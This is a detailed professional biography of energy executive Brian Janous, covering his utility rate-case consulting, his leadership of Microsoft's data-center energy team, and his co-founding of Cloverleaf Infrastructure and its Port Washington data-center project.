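# Brian Janous: a professional biography, from energy consulting to Microsoft and Cloverleaf Infrastructure

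## Early career in energy consulting, and why Microsoft hired an energy specialist

Brian Janous is an American energy executive who works on supplying electricity to data centers, the buildings full of servers that run online services and AI. He was a consultant to large industrial power users for about 11 years. In 2011 he joined Microsoft as the first employee of its data-center energy team, and he left in 2023 as vice president of energy. The next year he co-founded Cloverleaf Infrastructure, which prepares land with a power supply for data centers.

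| Period | Organization | Posts |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 to 2011 | Brubaker & Associates, St. Louis | Consultant; senior consultant by 2008 |
| Late 2011 to mid-2023 | Microsoft | Utility architect; director of energy strategy by spring 2013; later general manager, then vice president of energy |
| February 2024 onward | Cloverleaf Infrastructure | Co-founder; chief strategy officer, later chief commercial officer |

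Janous wrote in *Microsoft's Energy and Efficiency Evolution to Power the Cloud*, a company blog post of September 2012, that he joined Microsoft "in late 2011". Panettieri (2023), in *Microsoft Resignation*, reported his departure on June 30, 2023. The founding date of Cloverleaf comes from an interview with DCD, a data center trade publication.

### Brubaker & Associates

Janous entered the University of Missouri in Columbia in 1995 and graduated in 2000 with two degrees, one in finance and banking and one in philosophy. He added philosophy after a friend pointed out, at the start of his final year, that they had taken so many humanities electives that one more year would get them a philosophy major. Janous told this story in a podcast interview, Watt It Takes' *Cloverleaf Infrastructure Co-Founder and CCO Brian Janous* (2025), where he also said that finance and philosophy are both about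 systems, which is what he likes about energy markets too. He earned an MBA from Webster University in 2004, studying in the evenings.

Janous knew almost nothing about energy when he took his first job. He could have gone into sales for twice the money but wanted a steady paycheck, so he joined Brubaker & Associates, a St. Louis firm that advises on energy purchasing and utility regulation. Most of its clients were large industrial and institutional customers. The firm compared supply offers for them on price and reliability, helped negotiate their contracts with utilities, studied what it cost a utility to serve them, and gave technical support on legislation. Speaker biographies, such as one from the conference organizer Smart Energy Decisions, list 12 years in the energy industry before Microsoft, but by his sworn account it was nearer 11.

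Much of the work involved rate cases. A local utility in the United States is usually a monopoly, and a state commission sets its prices. When the utility wants to charge more, it files a case asking for prices that cover its running costs and pay investors a return on the capital it has invested. Large customers have a lot to lose, so they pool their money to hire lawyers and expert witnesses to argue for a smaller increase. Janous started by preparing testimony for these cases. On Watt It Takes, he described the work as mundane but also "the lifeblood of this industry", because every dollar in the power business passes through somebody's bill.

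In one such case, in 2008, Missouri-American Water asked the Missouri Public Service Commission to let it raise its water and sewer rates. A group of big customers, the Missouri Industrial Energy Consumers, hired Brubaker. Commissions set water and electricity prices in much the same way. Janous testified on the return on equity the commission should allow, which is the company's yearly profit as a percentage of shareholders' money. In the *Direct Testimony and Exhibits of Brian A. Janous* (2008), he recommended 10.03%. The company had about $343 million of equity, so each percentage point was worth about $3.4 million a year before tax.

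Nobody can observe the return that investors require, so witnesses estimate it with models. Missouri-American had no traded shares of its own, and Janous ran his models on two groups of listed companies, one of water utilities and one of gas utilities. The simplest model treats a share as a claim on all its future dividends:

K = D₁ / P₀ + G

Here K is the return investors require, D₁ is next year's dividend, P₀ is today's share price, and G is the rate at which dividends grow forever. For the water companies this came to 3.26% + 9.70% = 12.96%, which would have helped the utility. Janous rejected this result because the 9.70% was analysts' growth forecast for only the next three to five years, when water companies were replacing old plant, and no company can forever grow faster than the economy it sells in. Economists expected the US economy to grow by about 4.9% a year. So he used the analysts'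 rate for the first five years, lowered it over the next four, and held it at 4.9% after that. This reduced the estimate to 9.02% for the water group and 9.30% for the gas group, an average of 9.16%.

His two other methods start from bond yields and add a premium for the risk of owning shares. One gave 10.02% and the other 11.02%, or 10.76% without the water companies, whose share prices he thought were unusually volatile at the time. He averaged two midpoints between his lowest and highest estimates, 10.09% with the water companies and 9.96% without them.

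There is a fair amount of judgment in this. Pauline Ahern, the company's witness, disputed the slowdown in growth, arguing that no evidence showed utilities settling at the growth rate of the economy. Janous replied in the *Surrebuttal Testimony and Schedule of Brian A. Janous* (2008) that his assumption was, if anything, generous to the company, since electricity use had grown more slowly than the economy and there was no reason to expect water use to differ. His point about electricity was sound and held for years. In Odd Lots' *What Surging AI Demand Means for Electricity Markets*, a podcast recorded in April 2024, he put the growth in US electricity demand over the previous 15 to 20 years at close to zero. The 10.03% was one side's position. According to the docket of the Missouri Public Service Commission, parties to the case filed settlements on certain issues at the end of October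 2008, and the commission postponed the hearing.

By then Janous had also testified in Illinois and Wisconsin, and had helped clients plan their purchases in places where large customers can choose a supplier. In Latitude Media's *What comes after the data center backlash*, a 2026 podcast interview, he said he thought his first data-center project was in 2006, though no independent record confirms this.

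Toward the end he was advising companies, including Microsoft, on their first power purchase agreements (PPAs), which are long-term contracts to buy the output of a power plant, often a wind or solar farm. His work for Microsoft may have been more groundwork than signed deals, since in September 2012 he still described long-term purchases as something the company had been evaluating. He found the PPA market very inefficient and began a business plan for a company to improve it, similar to what LevelTen Energy, a PPA marketplace, later became. He also kept pushing Brubaker to enter new lines of business, but the partners were doing well from the old ones and kept resisting. He told Watt It Takes that this disagreement eventually led him to leave.

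### How a data center gets its electricity

A data center needs a grid connection and a source of power, which are largely separate problems. For the connection, the developer works with the local utility or transmission company on how big the site will be and how much power it will draw at any given time, and the utility must have the lines, substations and transformers to carry that load. The power can be generated hundreds of miles away. A company that signs a power purchase agreement (PPA) with a wind farm does not get that farm's electrons delivered to its servers. As Janous explained to Odd Lots, the data center and the house down the street draw on the same grid, and the buyer can influence the mix of plants feeding it.

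In the Texas Tribune's *Brian Janous* (2013), an interview about a Texas wind contract, Janous explained that the finances also have two layers. The data center still buys retail power from its local utility, while the wind contract belongs to the wholesale market, where generators, utilities and large buyers trade. If natural gas becomes more expensive, the retail bill rises, but the contracted wind power becomes more valuable, which offsets part of the bill. This kind of power purchase agreement (PPA) protects the company against rising prices and can get a wind farm built, but it doesn't help connect a new site to the grid.

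Connecting a data center to the grid is hard mainly because of peak demand, the highest load the grid must serve. Most of the time there is plenty of power, but a utility has to plan for the few hottest hours of summer and coldest hours of winter, with a reserve on top, or risk blackouts. Data centers run day and night, so they draw nearly their full load at the peak. A 100-megawatt (MW) site, which uses a tenth of the output of a large nuclear reactor, adds close to 100 MW to the peak the utility must plan for. If the system has no spare capacity, the utility has to build a new plant, even though it may stand idle for much of the year. Wind and solar contracts do little to help, because nobody can guarantee wind on the hottest afternoon.

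The sites also have their own emergency power "behind the meter", meaning on the customer's side of the utility connection. Batteries in an uninterruptible power supply (UPS) keep the servers running until backup generators start. In 2012 Microsoft took nearly all its data-center electricity from local grids and, Janous wrote, kept diesel generators at all of its data centers. In *Cloud Computing Creates Opportunities for Greater Efficiency!*, he wrote that running them cost several times the price of grid power, not counting the cost of buying and maintaining them.

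Software could replace some generators. Part of Microsoft's Chicago data center had none, and when a lightning strike cut off the utility supply in 2011, software moved the work to another site. According to Microsoft, the applications kept running, with slightly longer network delays. The newest phase of its site in Boydton, Virginia, was also designed without generators.

Companies built the first cloud data centers near the hubs where fiber-optic lines meet, which is why Northern Virginia and Amsterdam came to have so many. They could take electricity for granted, because a data center drew perhaps 50 or 100 MW and utilities had spare capacity, having built for growth in demand that never came. Land was also cheap. In an earlier interview with Latitude Media, Janous put it at about 1% of the cost of owning and running a data center, servers included, over 15 years. A company could buy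 a plot early and count on opening a data center there within about 18 months. The firms that built data centers and leased out space in them therefore hired for skill in real estate and fiber, and had few people who understood power.

Around the middle of the 2010s, cloud companies began building closer to their customers, in one country after another. They organized these sites into regions, which are clusters of data centers close enough together to appear to customers as one machine. Janous recalled on Odd Lots that Microsoft added close to one region a month between fall 2019 and spring 2022. His account that companies chose sites primarily for network access has exceptions. Microsoft opened one of its early large data centers around 2007 in Quincy, a farm town in central Washington, drawn by cheap power from the dams on the Columbia River.

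### The call from Microsoft

In the summer of 2011, a Microsoft manager telephoned Janous and asked him to start an energy team. The caller was evidently Christian Belady, whom Microsoft listed in 2013 as general manager of data center services, though the automatic transcript of the interview garbles the surname. Janous argued that he should just carry on consulting. He told Odd Lots that being the energy person at a tech company had sounded like "a dead end job", because he could not see why such a company would ever care about energy. The manager answered that there was something to "this whole cloud thing" and that energy would become central to it. Janous took the job, expecting to stay a couple of years, and moved to Seattle that December.

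Janous did have doubts about the job. An interviewer for the Texas Tribune was already asking him about them in November 2013, when few people outside the industry gave data-center power much thought. He said then that the cloud's growth and the energy it would need had won him over. Henretig (2014) gave a similar reason in *Greenspotting*, a post on Microsoft's blog, writing that Janous saw the job as a meeting point of energy and IT when both industries were changing. Janous has told the story several times since AI made electricity scarce, and stories like this tend to be embellished as the job grows in importance.

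Inside Microsoft, energy was still a cost to keep down. "We were just paying utility bills," Janous told Latitude Media. He used to warn recruits that energy would never matter to the company the way Office did, and a former manager guessed that Steve Ballmer, then the chief executive, thought about it for one minute a year. Electricity was among the largest expenses of a data center, as Janous wrote in his 2012 posts, but data centers were still a small part of a company that made most of its money selling software.

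Microsoft's 2012 posts give plausible reasons for hiring an energy specialist, though they are company publicity. Microsoft wanted cheaper and more reliable power for services that could not go down. It had also committed to carbon neutrality from July 2012 and made each business unit responsible for its own emissions, which gave the people running data centers a financial reason to care where their electricity came from. Microsoft also had to answer critics. In September 2012 the New York Times ran a series on the power use of data centers, including Microsoft's diesel generators in Quincy, and Janous wrote the company's reply less than a year into the job.

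Microsoft had been buying electricity for its data centers long before Janous arrived, but it had no team for the purpose. Someone other than Janous confirms this. DCD's *Microsoft's newly appointed VP of energy departs* quotes a 2023 internal email in which Aditya Dalmia, a corporate vice president, called him "the first employee on the Energy team". His first title was utility architect, in a group named Data Center Advanced Development. By spring 2013, when McDowd's *Brian Janous to keynote Data Center World Conference April 29th* announced his speech in Las Vegas, he was Microsoft's director of energy strategy.

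## Building and leading Microsoft's data-center energy team, 2011 to 2023

### From one employee to about 100

On his first day at Microsoft, which he dates to November 2011, Janous asked an engineer to explain how a data center worked. The engineer described the backup generators and then the UPS batteries. Janous told Latitude Media that he interrupted to ask whether a data center was just a power plant and a storage plant next to a big room of servers, and the engineer said it pretty much was. Janous thought Microsoft could do far more with this equipment than keep it for emergencies, and his team later tried to prove it in Cheyenne, Wyoming, and in Dublin.

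Janous estimates that Microsoft's data centers totaled a couple of hundred megawatts at the start of the decade, and that the team had to find tens or at most hundreds of megawatts more each year. By the end of the decade, the total was in gigawatts. According to the biography published with the Hidden Forces podcast interview *How to Remake the Electric Grid for AI*, Janous managed more than 100 employees and oversaw the signing of over 15 GW of renewable power purchase agreements (PPAs). He also helped plan the sites and growth of over 4 GW of data centers in more than 40 countries.

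Speakers usually supply such biographies themselves, and no independent source confirms these totals, though the totals are consistent with each other. Over a year, wind and solar farms produce about 25 to 45% of their maximum output, so 15 GW of contracts would average roughly 4 to 7 GW.

Janous was still director of energy strategy in March 2017. By that October, he was signing posts on the Microsoft environment blog as general manager of energy. According to a speaker biography from his years as general manager, he was also responsible for land acquisition strategy.

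### The first wind contracts

Microsoft was already buying renewable energy certificates, which let a company claim wind or solar output without buying the power. In eWeek's *Microsoft Goes Green(er) With Texas Wind Power Deal*, Rob Bernard, Microsoft's chief environmental strategist, said these purchases totaled more than 2.3 billion kilowatt-hours and called a direct contract the next stage. The company signed three large direct contracts in the next three years.

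| Wind farm | Place | Size | Announced | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keechi | Jack County, Texas | 110 MW | November 2013 | 20 years |
| Pilot Hill | Illinois, 60 miles south of Chicago | 175 MW | July 2014 | 20 years |
| Bloom | Kansas | 178 MW | November 2016 | 10 years |

The Texas contract was Microsoft's first long-term renewable energy purchase, Janous wrote in *Microsoft Announces New Investment to Power a Greener Cloud*, and it covered the wind farm's entire output. *Microsoft enters 20-year deal for Texas wind power* (Plushnick-Masti, 2013) reported that the farm would cost $200 million and that Microsoft was paying for the power with the carbon fee it charged its divisions for each ton they emitted.

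A wind farm developer has to borrow most of the money for the turbines, so it needs to show lenders a dependable income. In a contract like this, Microsoft provides that income by promising a fixed price for each megawatt-hour (MWh) over 20 years. The wind farm's power sells on the grid at the hourly wholesale price. Microsoft keeps the difference when that price is above the fixed price and pays it when the price is below.

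Microsoft did not disclose the price it agreed to pay for Keechi's power. If it was, for example, $30 per MWh, Microsoft would gain $10 on each MWh when the wholesale price was $40 and lose $10 when it was $20. Keechi was expected to produce about 430,000 MWh a year, so each dollar of difference between the two prices would be worth about $430,000 a year.

This suited Microsoft, which was committing itself to decades of electricity bills. According to Trellis' *Inside Microsoft's wind energy strategy*, powering a data center over its lifetime can cost up to twice as much as building it, and the energy team won approval for the purchase partly by showing that it would save money. The developer, RES Americas, said Keechi would not have gone ahead without Microsoft. A $200 million wind farm with no guaranteed buyer would have been harder to finance, though RES Americas also had reason to flatter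 its customer.

A wind farm paid a fixed price per MWh still earns nothing on a still day. The Kansas contract dealt with this weather risk through an insurer, Allianz Risk Transfer. According to Smart Energy Decisions' *Microsoft wind deal recognized for financial innovation* (2017), the arrangement swapped the wind farm's revenue, which varies with the wind and the power price in each hour, for a fixed annual payment. Microsoft was the first buyer to take part and received the right to claim the output as renewable. In an interview published by Microsoft (2017), Janous said nobody had used the reinsurance market this way for a renewable project before. He hoped that treating wind farms like any other asset would bring in cheaper capital.

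### Generators as a power plant in Cheyenne

Microsoft assigned the Kansas wind power, along with 59 MW from two wind farms in Wyoming, to its data center in Cheyenne. Together, these sources would produce as much energy in a year as the site used. But matching annual use does not guarantee power when demand peaks, and the local utility, Black Hills Energy, faced an upcoming shortage.

The data center had grown much larger than originally planned. Black Hills told Microsoft it would not have enough generation for the next expansion and proposed a new power plant. Janous pointed out that Microsoft was about to install backup generators that amounted to a power plant of their own. "Why build two plants when you could build one?" he said in an account published by Microsoft.

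The usual diesel generators were unsuitable because the utility might need to run them far more often than backup units normally run. The team tested newer natural gas generators and showed that they could protect the servers and supply the utility at peak times. Gas was also cleaner and cheaper to run. Janous then worked for nearly three years with Chris Kilpatrick, the utility's director of rates, on arrangements that included a new tariff, which sets the prices and conditions for a class of customer. The Wyoming Public Service Commission approved the tariff.

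When demand in the area gets close to the limit, Black Hills can call on the data center's generators. The data center then runs on its own power instead of the grid's. If it had been drawing 50 MW, the utility has 50 MW more for everyone else, as much as a new 50 MW plant would have provided. Black Hills therefore doesn't need to build a plant to cover the data center's share of the peak, and its other customers don't have to pay for one.

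Microsoft published this account, but it quotes Kilpatrick in support, as well as the finding in the commission's order that the tariff "eliminates rate impacts and other risks for customers" from large new loads. The climate benefit is less clear because the generators burn gas, as the plant they replaced probably would have, though Janous argued that fast-starting units would make it easier to add wind to the system.

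Few companies copied the idea. Janous told Data Center Dynamics in 2024 that data centers had not been under enough pressure to change and that their designers "want to do things the same way every time."

### Batteries and connection rules in Dublin

In Dublin, the team worked on backup batteries. An ordinary uninterruptible power supply (UPS) keeps its batteries fully charged in case of an outage. Janous told Latitude Media that Microsoft installed a version that could respond to signals from the grid and provide ancillary services, the short-term adjustments that keep a power system stable. He gave no figures for the project's size or results.

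Supply and demand on a grid must match at every moment, and when a power plant fails, the frequency of the alternating current begins to fall. A data center's battery can respond in a fraction of a second by carrying part of the building's load, so the building takes less from the grid. The battery recharges once other plants have made up the shortfall. It must always keep enough charge to protect the servers.

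Ireland is a good place for this because its grid is small, with an all-island peak of about 7.5 GW, and has only limited links to other grids. The Irish grid operator, EirGrid, reported in its *Data Centre Constrained Area Overview* (2026) that some data centers had also been disturbing the frequency of the whole system by abruptly cutting their demand when the voltage fluctuated.

Janous told Latitude Media that Ireland's grid operator was heading for a moratorium on data centers until Microsoft convinced it to connect them on the condition that they be "dispatchable," meaning able to switch to their own power when the operator asks. Irish documents support part of his account.

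The idea was in circulation by 2018, when Ireland's Commission for Regulation of Utilities included flexible demand from data centers among its remedies for Dublin's shortage of capacity. EirGrid's *Consultation on Data Centre Connection Offer Process & Policy* (2020) says the grid operator adopted a policy in June 2019 that offered firm grid capacity to data centers that installed their own dispatchable generation. EirGrid revised the policy after comments from several unnamed data-center customers, which could have included Microsoft.

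*Security of Supply and Data Centre Connections*, a briefing by the law firm Matheson, describes how Ireland's energy regulator, the CRU, rejected the threatened moratorium on data centers in 2021. On May 27 EirGrid warned the CRU that data centers might take 25 to 33% of Ireland's electricity by 2030. Twelve days later the CRU published three options. It rejected doing nothing because that would lead to blackouts, and it rejected a moratorium because there were other ways to manage demand. It proposed instead to favor data centers that could generate their own power or cut their consumption on request, and only then collected the industry's comments on the proposal.

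The CRU finalized the policy that November. It kept the right to impose a moratorium later, according to Data Centre Review's *CRU issues new criteria for data centre grid connection applications* (2021). In an answer published by the Oireachtas (2023), the government told the Irish parliament that the decision required new data centers to have enough on-site generation or storage to meet their own demand.

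But the new rules also required EirGrid to consider whether a site was in a part of the grid that was short of capacity, and within weeks it was telling companies that it would connect no new data centers in the Dublin area until at least 2028. RTÉ's *Data centre operators getting to grips with EirGrid's Dublin connection moratorium* described this as effectively a regional ban, although projects with signed agreements could go ahead.

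Microsoft's Dublin campus fits Janous's description of gas generators behind the meter. Data Center Dynamics' *Microsoft planning 170MW gas power plant at Dublin campus* linked the plant to the company's worries about the grid, and Global Energy Monitor's *Microsoft Dublin Data Center power station* lists it as operating.

Janous is right that Ireland chose on-site power over a formal national ban on new data centers, and Microsoft may well have argued for that choice. But the policy developed over several years, the regulator issued it, and no independent account credits Microsoft with changing anyone's mind. The policy also failed to keep Dublin open to new data centers.

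The CRU replaced the 2021 rules in December 2025. A large new data center must now provide enough generation or storage, on site or nearby, to match the maximum power it is allowed to draw from the grid, and that generation or storage must sell into the wholesale market. Within six years of being switched on, the data center must also cover at least 80% of its yearly consumption with new renewable projects in Ireland. EirGrid's *Data Centre Connection Offer Process and Policy Version 3* (2026) put these rules into practice in May 2026, while a court challenge to them was pending.

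Greater Dublin remains closed to new data centers in practice, partly because of the generators they must bring. When a short circuit occurs, every nearby generator feeds current into it, and the circuit breakers have to be strong enough to cut that current off. Dublin already has trouble with these surges, and EirGrid says the new generators would make them worse. EirGrid sees room for perhaps 150 to 300 MW of new data centers around Galway, Limerick and Cork, and advises developers to assume that many sites will have to wait until the mid-2030s.

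### The pledge to be carbon negative by 2030

In late 2016, wind, solar and hydropower supplied about 44% of the electricity for Microsoft's data centers, and the company was aiming for 50% by 2018. Janous told Latitude Media that he was "at the table" with Microsoft's executives in late 2019 when they worked out how the company could become carbon negative by 2030, which means removing more carbon from the air than it emits. Microsoft announced the pledge in January 2020. It is unclear from his account how much of the plan was his own work.

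By 2024 Janous thought the big technology companies' climate targets were "probably not achievable" by the dates they had set. The forecasts behind Microsoft's pledge did not account for the pandemic, the equipment shortages that followed, the long waits to connect new wind and solar farms, or AI. He said he knew of no company that had said outright it would miss its 2030 goal.

The grid also changed. In the 2010s technology companies were growing but overall power demand was not, so each wind farm they paid for displaced some fossil fuel. Janous told Odd Lots that once the companies' growth pushed up total demand, utilities responded by planning gas plants and keeping old coal plants open. Emissions from the grid could then rise even if a company signed as many wind contracts as before.

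In May 2024 Microsoft reported that its emissions had risen by about 30% since it made the pledge. Janous praised the company for saying so. He had left by then and could only guess at its thinking, but suspected that priorities had shifted. A few years earlier, carbon-free power from a data center's first day had been close to non-negotiable. Now, he thought, companies wanted power immediately and a plausible route to making it carbon-free later.

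### When power became the limit

Even before the AI boom, Microsoft was running short of places where it could get power for data centers, with Singapore and London already difficult. Janous said that in about the two years before mid-2022, his team moved to a "power first" approach, looking for available electricity before choosing a site.

The main reason was that the same percentage growth requires more additional power as a company gets larger. A company whose data centers use 200 MW and grow by 25% a year needs another 50 MW the next year, which a utility with spare capacity can easily supply. At 2,000 MW, the same growth rate requires another 500 MW, and the amount added increases every year after that.

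In the summer of 2022, colleagues began asking Janous odd questions about how big a single data center could be. At the end of the 2010s, all the buildings in a large region together used a few hundred megawatts. Now people were asking about a gigawatt in one region. He connected the questions with OpenAI, which Microsoft had invested in and whose next models people at Microsoft were starting to discuss. Training a large model requires thousands of chips to exchange data constantly. As Janous understood it (he says chip architecture is not his field), the chips had to be in one building or on one campus, so Microsoft could no longer spread the demand over several cities.

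Very few points on the grid could supply that much. The utility American Electric Power has an unusually large network of 765-kilovolt lines, the highest voltage in the country. Janous told Data Center Dynamics that Amazon, Meta, Google and Microsoft all bought land near those lines in Ohio and Indiana.

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and its popularity surprised even people who had known the release was coming. Janous said the real shock came the following spring, when a new model scored so much higher on standard tests that he realized the power industry could not keep up.

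When he tells this story, he calls the first release GPT-3 and the second GPT-3.5, but ChatGPT ran on GPT-3.5 from the start, and the model that followed in March 2023 was GPT-4. The sequence he describes is otherwise correct, and the mistake doesn't affect his point about speed.

Utilities' forecasts changed just as quickly. Janous told Odd Lots that in 2021 Dominion, which serves the data centers of Northern Virginia, expected demand to grow by less than 10% over 15 years, but by 2023 it expected demand to double. Attitudes inside Microsoft changed too. Shortly before Janous left, the head of corporate strategy told him that Microsoft was "really just an energy company", because its business now depended on getting enough power and chips.

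All of this is Janous's recollection from 2024, when he was running a business built on the shortage of power. The shift to power-first siting is also hard to date exactly, since he told Latitude Media that it began around 2020 and Odd Lots that the realization came in mid-2022. Most likely, power was a constraint only in some places at first, and AI made it a general one.

### Departure in 2023

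Janous joined Microsoft as a utility architect and worked there for almost 12 years. He became a general manager in 2017, and Microsoft promoted him to vice president of energy in about May 2023, roughly a month before he left. Introductions sometimes make it unclear how late he received that title. A host of Odd Lots, for instance, asked why Microsoft had wanted to hire a "VP of energy."

Janous wrote on LinkedIn that he wanted some time off to consider what to do next. Panettieri reported that Business Insider had obtained an internal email saying he was leaving to "pursue his next opportunity". A year later, while promoting a new company, he gave Data Center Dynamics a fuller explanation. He said that Microsoft had done plenty of innovation but that his work there was inevitably about day-to-day delivery, and that he had come to believe utilities were not ready for the data centers companies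 were planning.

At least six other leaders had left Microsoft's Cloud Operations and Innovation group in the year before Janous did, according to a Business Insider report that Data Center Dynamics summarized. In 2022, Data Center Dynamics had also reported departures from the wider cloud business, including its head of global infrastructure and its vice president of data center construction, who left for Meta. The reports do not link the departures to a common cause. Microsoft said that the group's leadership continued to evolve and that the team was growing. It did not name a successor at the time, but Bobby Hollis joined as vice president of energy before the end of the year, according to his Microsoft staff profile.

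## Cloverleaf Infrastructure: preparing land and power for data centers

### From Microsoft to a new company

After leaving Microsoft, Janous spent nearly a year deciding what to do next. He took an advisory post at Green Strategies, a consulting firm in Washington, D.C., and joined the boards of LineVision and VEIR, two companies that try to move more power along existing grid routes. LineVision makes sensors for transmission lines. Heat limits how much current a line can carry, and utilities usually plan for a hot, still day. When the sensors detect a cooling wind, utilities can send more power over the same line. VEIR develops superconducting lines, which carry far more power than ordinary ones in the same space.

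He then founded Cloverleaf Infrastructure with David Berry and Jonathan Abebe. According to EnergyCapital's *Houston-based clean energy site developer raises $300M to decarbonize big tech projects*, Berry, the chief executive, had co-founded the clean energy and transmission developers Clean Line Energy Partners and ConnectGen. Abebe, the chief technology officer, came from a senior post at the US Department of Energy. Nur Bernhardt, a director of energy strategy at Microsoft, joined them as vice president. The company has offices in Houston, where Berry lives, and Seattle.

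Sources disagree about when Cloverleaf was founded. Janous told Data Center Dynamics it was February 2024, while EnergyCapital wrote in July 2024 that the three had founded the company "last year". The evidence favors 2024, because the environmental group NRDC, which has no reason to support Cloverleaf's account, also gives that as the year of incorporation in *Lowndes County, Alabama Residents Call for Accountability and Transparency*. The founders may well have been working together before they registered the company.

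By summer, Cloverleaf had raised money to develop its own sites. One early biography of Janous calls it a consulting firm, which may have been accurate in its first weeks. Janous started as chief strategy officer and was chief commercial officer by the public launch in July, so he held the first title for a few months at most.

At the launch, Cloverleaf Infrastructure (2024) announced capital commitments of over $300 million from two private equity firms, NGP and Sandbrook Capital, with contributions from its own managers. A commitment is a promise to provide money as the company needs it. In Latitude Media's *Investors embrace Cloverleaf's energy-first approach to data centers*, Janous explained the investors' interest by saying that land and power had always been the smallest part of a data center's budget, at a couple of percent, but had become "the most critical piece". On a $15 billion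 campus, 2% is $300 million, so a fairly small company can prepare the land and power that the rest of the project depends on.

### How the business works

Cloverleaf sells "powered land", the industry's term for a site that has its permits and a utility agreement to supply electricity by a known date. It looks for sites that could support 500 MW to more than 1 GW. In 2024 it was also talking to large real estate investment trusts, which own property on behalf of shareholders, about whether any of their land could support a data center.

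Even if a site is near a power line, the utility may have no capacity to spare when demand peaks. Janous expected to spend up to a year working with a utility on a plan to supply some power soon and more later. The plan might include batteries placed around the system, or grid-enhancing technologies such as LineVision's sensors. For example, if the local grid could deliver 400 MW to a site for all but a few hours a year, and only 300 MW in those hours, a battery could supply the other 100 MW. The utility could then promise 400 MW all year without waiting for a new line or power plant.

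Meanwhile, Cloverleaf signs up landowners and asks the local government for zoning approval. It often pays landowners for options, which give it the right to buy at an agreed price by a certain date, so it does not have to buy hundreds of acres before it knows whether the project will work. Once the agreements are in place, it sells the site to a company that will build on it. In Insight on Business' *Northeast Wisconsin data center ready, according to developer*, Aaron Bilyeu, Cloverleaf's chief development officer, named Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, Google and Oracle as the kind of buyer it has in mind.

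Cloverleaf does not build the data centers. "We will never do that," Janous told Data Center Dynamics, and said the company had no interest in investing its capital that way. An investment of $300 million would pay for about 2% of a $15 billion campus but could prepare several sites.

Until a buyer signs, Cloverleaf carries most of the financial risk. If the utility finds no capacity, the council refuses the zoning or no customer appears, Cloverleaf loses what it spent on studies, staff and land options. After the sale, the buyer takes on construction costs and the risk that its tenants will not pay. The utility's other customers can also lose money, because the utility may build power plants and lines for a data center that closes early or never opens. The neighbors have to live with whatever the buyer builds, which may not be what Cloverleaf described to them.

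### Port Washington, from farmland to Lighthouse

Cloverleaf's first public project was in Port Washington, Wisconsin, a small city on Lake Michigan about 25 miles north of Milwaukee. The plan covered more than 1,000 acres of farmland that a microchip maker had once considered. Bilyeu presented it to the city council in early January 2025 but said he could not yet give an exact acreage or power demand. In WPR's *Large data center may be coming to Port Washington*, he described data centers as "quiet, dark rooms and servers going blinky-blinky all day", with 50 to 100 employees each. Many landowners had already agreed to sell.

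The land lay in the Town of Port Washington, a separate local government, and a border agreement kept the city from annexing it until 2026. No buyer would commit to a site with that uncertainty. The town and city therefore approved an agreement that allowed earlier annexation of 1,900 acres, WPR's *Port Washington council OKs annexation deal for data center* reported. The agreement also protected the town if the project failed. Chris Smith, the city's attorney, said "everything becomes moot" unless Cloverleaf found a buyer and the city agreed to terms with that buyer.

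The buyer was Vantage Data Centers, a Denver company that builds and leases out data centers. By the time Vantage took over in 2025, Cloverleaf had secured land and power contracts, zoning, and the annexation agreements, according to BizTimes. Property records show that Vantage then bought nearly 1,000 acres for $50.6 million, all from private landowners. So Cloverleaf apparently never owned those parcels and instead transferred its right to buy them to Vantage. The records do not show what Vantage paid Cloverleaf for its work.

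The landowners got good prices. One 20-acre parcel assessed at $8,000 sold for more than $217,000, but Wisconsin assesses farmland by its value for farming, so the gain was smaller than those figures suggest.

The plans changed a good deal as the project moved from one company to the other.

| Date | Plan | Land | Power | Investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Cloverleaf's proposal | Over 1,000 acres | Not given | Not given |
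| Later in 2025 | Full concept discussed by Cloverleaf and the city | 1,900 acres | 3.5 GW | Not given |
| August 2025 | Vantage's agreement with the city | 672 acres | 1.3 GW | At least $8 billion |
| October 2025 | Lighthouse campus for OpenAI and Oracle | 672 acres | 902 MW for computing | Over $15 billion |

Vantage Data Centers (2025) announced the campus, Lighthouse, with OpenAI and Oracle as part of Stargate, OpenAI's program of very large data centers. The campus will have four buildings and is due in 2028. The 902 MW is for the computing equipment alone. The 1.3 GW in the city's agreement is for the whole campus, so it also has to cover cooling and other uses, and probably some margin.

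A 2025 interview about Cloverleaf's work describes a "Project Red Granite" whose figures differ from these. It is very probably the same project, since the company worked in Port Washington through an affiliate called Red Granite DevCo, LLC, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Cloverleaf reveals plans for 1,000-acre data center campus in Port Washington, Wisconsin*. Published figures for the site range from 902 MW to 3.5 GW, so the mismatch is only weak evidence that the projects are different.

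Janous's own part in the deal is hard to establish. Bilyeu was the one who appeared before the council, and the local reports mention Janous mainly as a co-founder.

Cloverleaf promised clean power when it launched, and Lighthouse meets that promise only in part. The city expected the power to come from a mix of wind, solar, batteries, nuclear and natural gas, with 70% of the capacity from zero-emission sources. Vantage is to buy enough renewable energy each year to match the rest.

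### Opposition in Port Washington

Residents objected from the start. Kim Tydrick, who lives near the site, worried about noise and light. Ben Donajkowski, who lives inside it, told the council that Cloverleaf could "promise the moon before they turn around and sell it", but could not guarantee what the buyer would do. His concern was reasonable, since the city's announcement says Vantage's plan differs from Cloverleaf's. The new plan is smaller, but Vantage has bought more than 1,900 acres, far more than Lighthouse needs, according to WUWM's *Port Washington voters approve TID referendum* (2026).

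The project had supporters too. The Daily Cardinal's *Wisconsin's latest data center battleground* (2025) describes union workers coming to meetings to speak for the construction jobs. Mayor Ted Neitzke IV said the city relied too heavily on homeowners' taxes after losing manufacturers. The city also wrote zoning rules on noise, lighting and landscaping, and said the campus would use about as much water as 65 homes because its cooling system recirculates water.

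Neitzke made a more ambitious tax forecast, saying the project could halve residents' property taxes. City of Port Washington's *Port Washington Common Council Approves Development Agreement for New Data Center Campus* (2025) estimated a near-term saving of $170 a year on a $350,000 home. At the tax rate in the city's example, that is less than a tenth of the city's part of the bill. Larger savings would come later because of how the city is paying for the new water mains, sewers and other works.

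Vantage pays for these works up front, at an estimated $175 million, and the city repays it through a tax incremental district (TID). In a TID, the extra property tax from new development goes toward the cost of the project instead of to the local governments for a set period, in this case up to 20 years. This protects the city if the campus fails, because the city repays Vantage only from that extra tax.

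Great Lakes Neighbors United, a residents' group, sued to overturn the district. Its *Amended complaint* (2026) called the payments in effect "a gift of public tax funds". It said they would total more than $458.6 million over 18 years, including interest, which is over two and a half times the estimated cost of the works. The city replied that Vantage was the only taxpayer putting money in.

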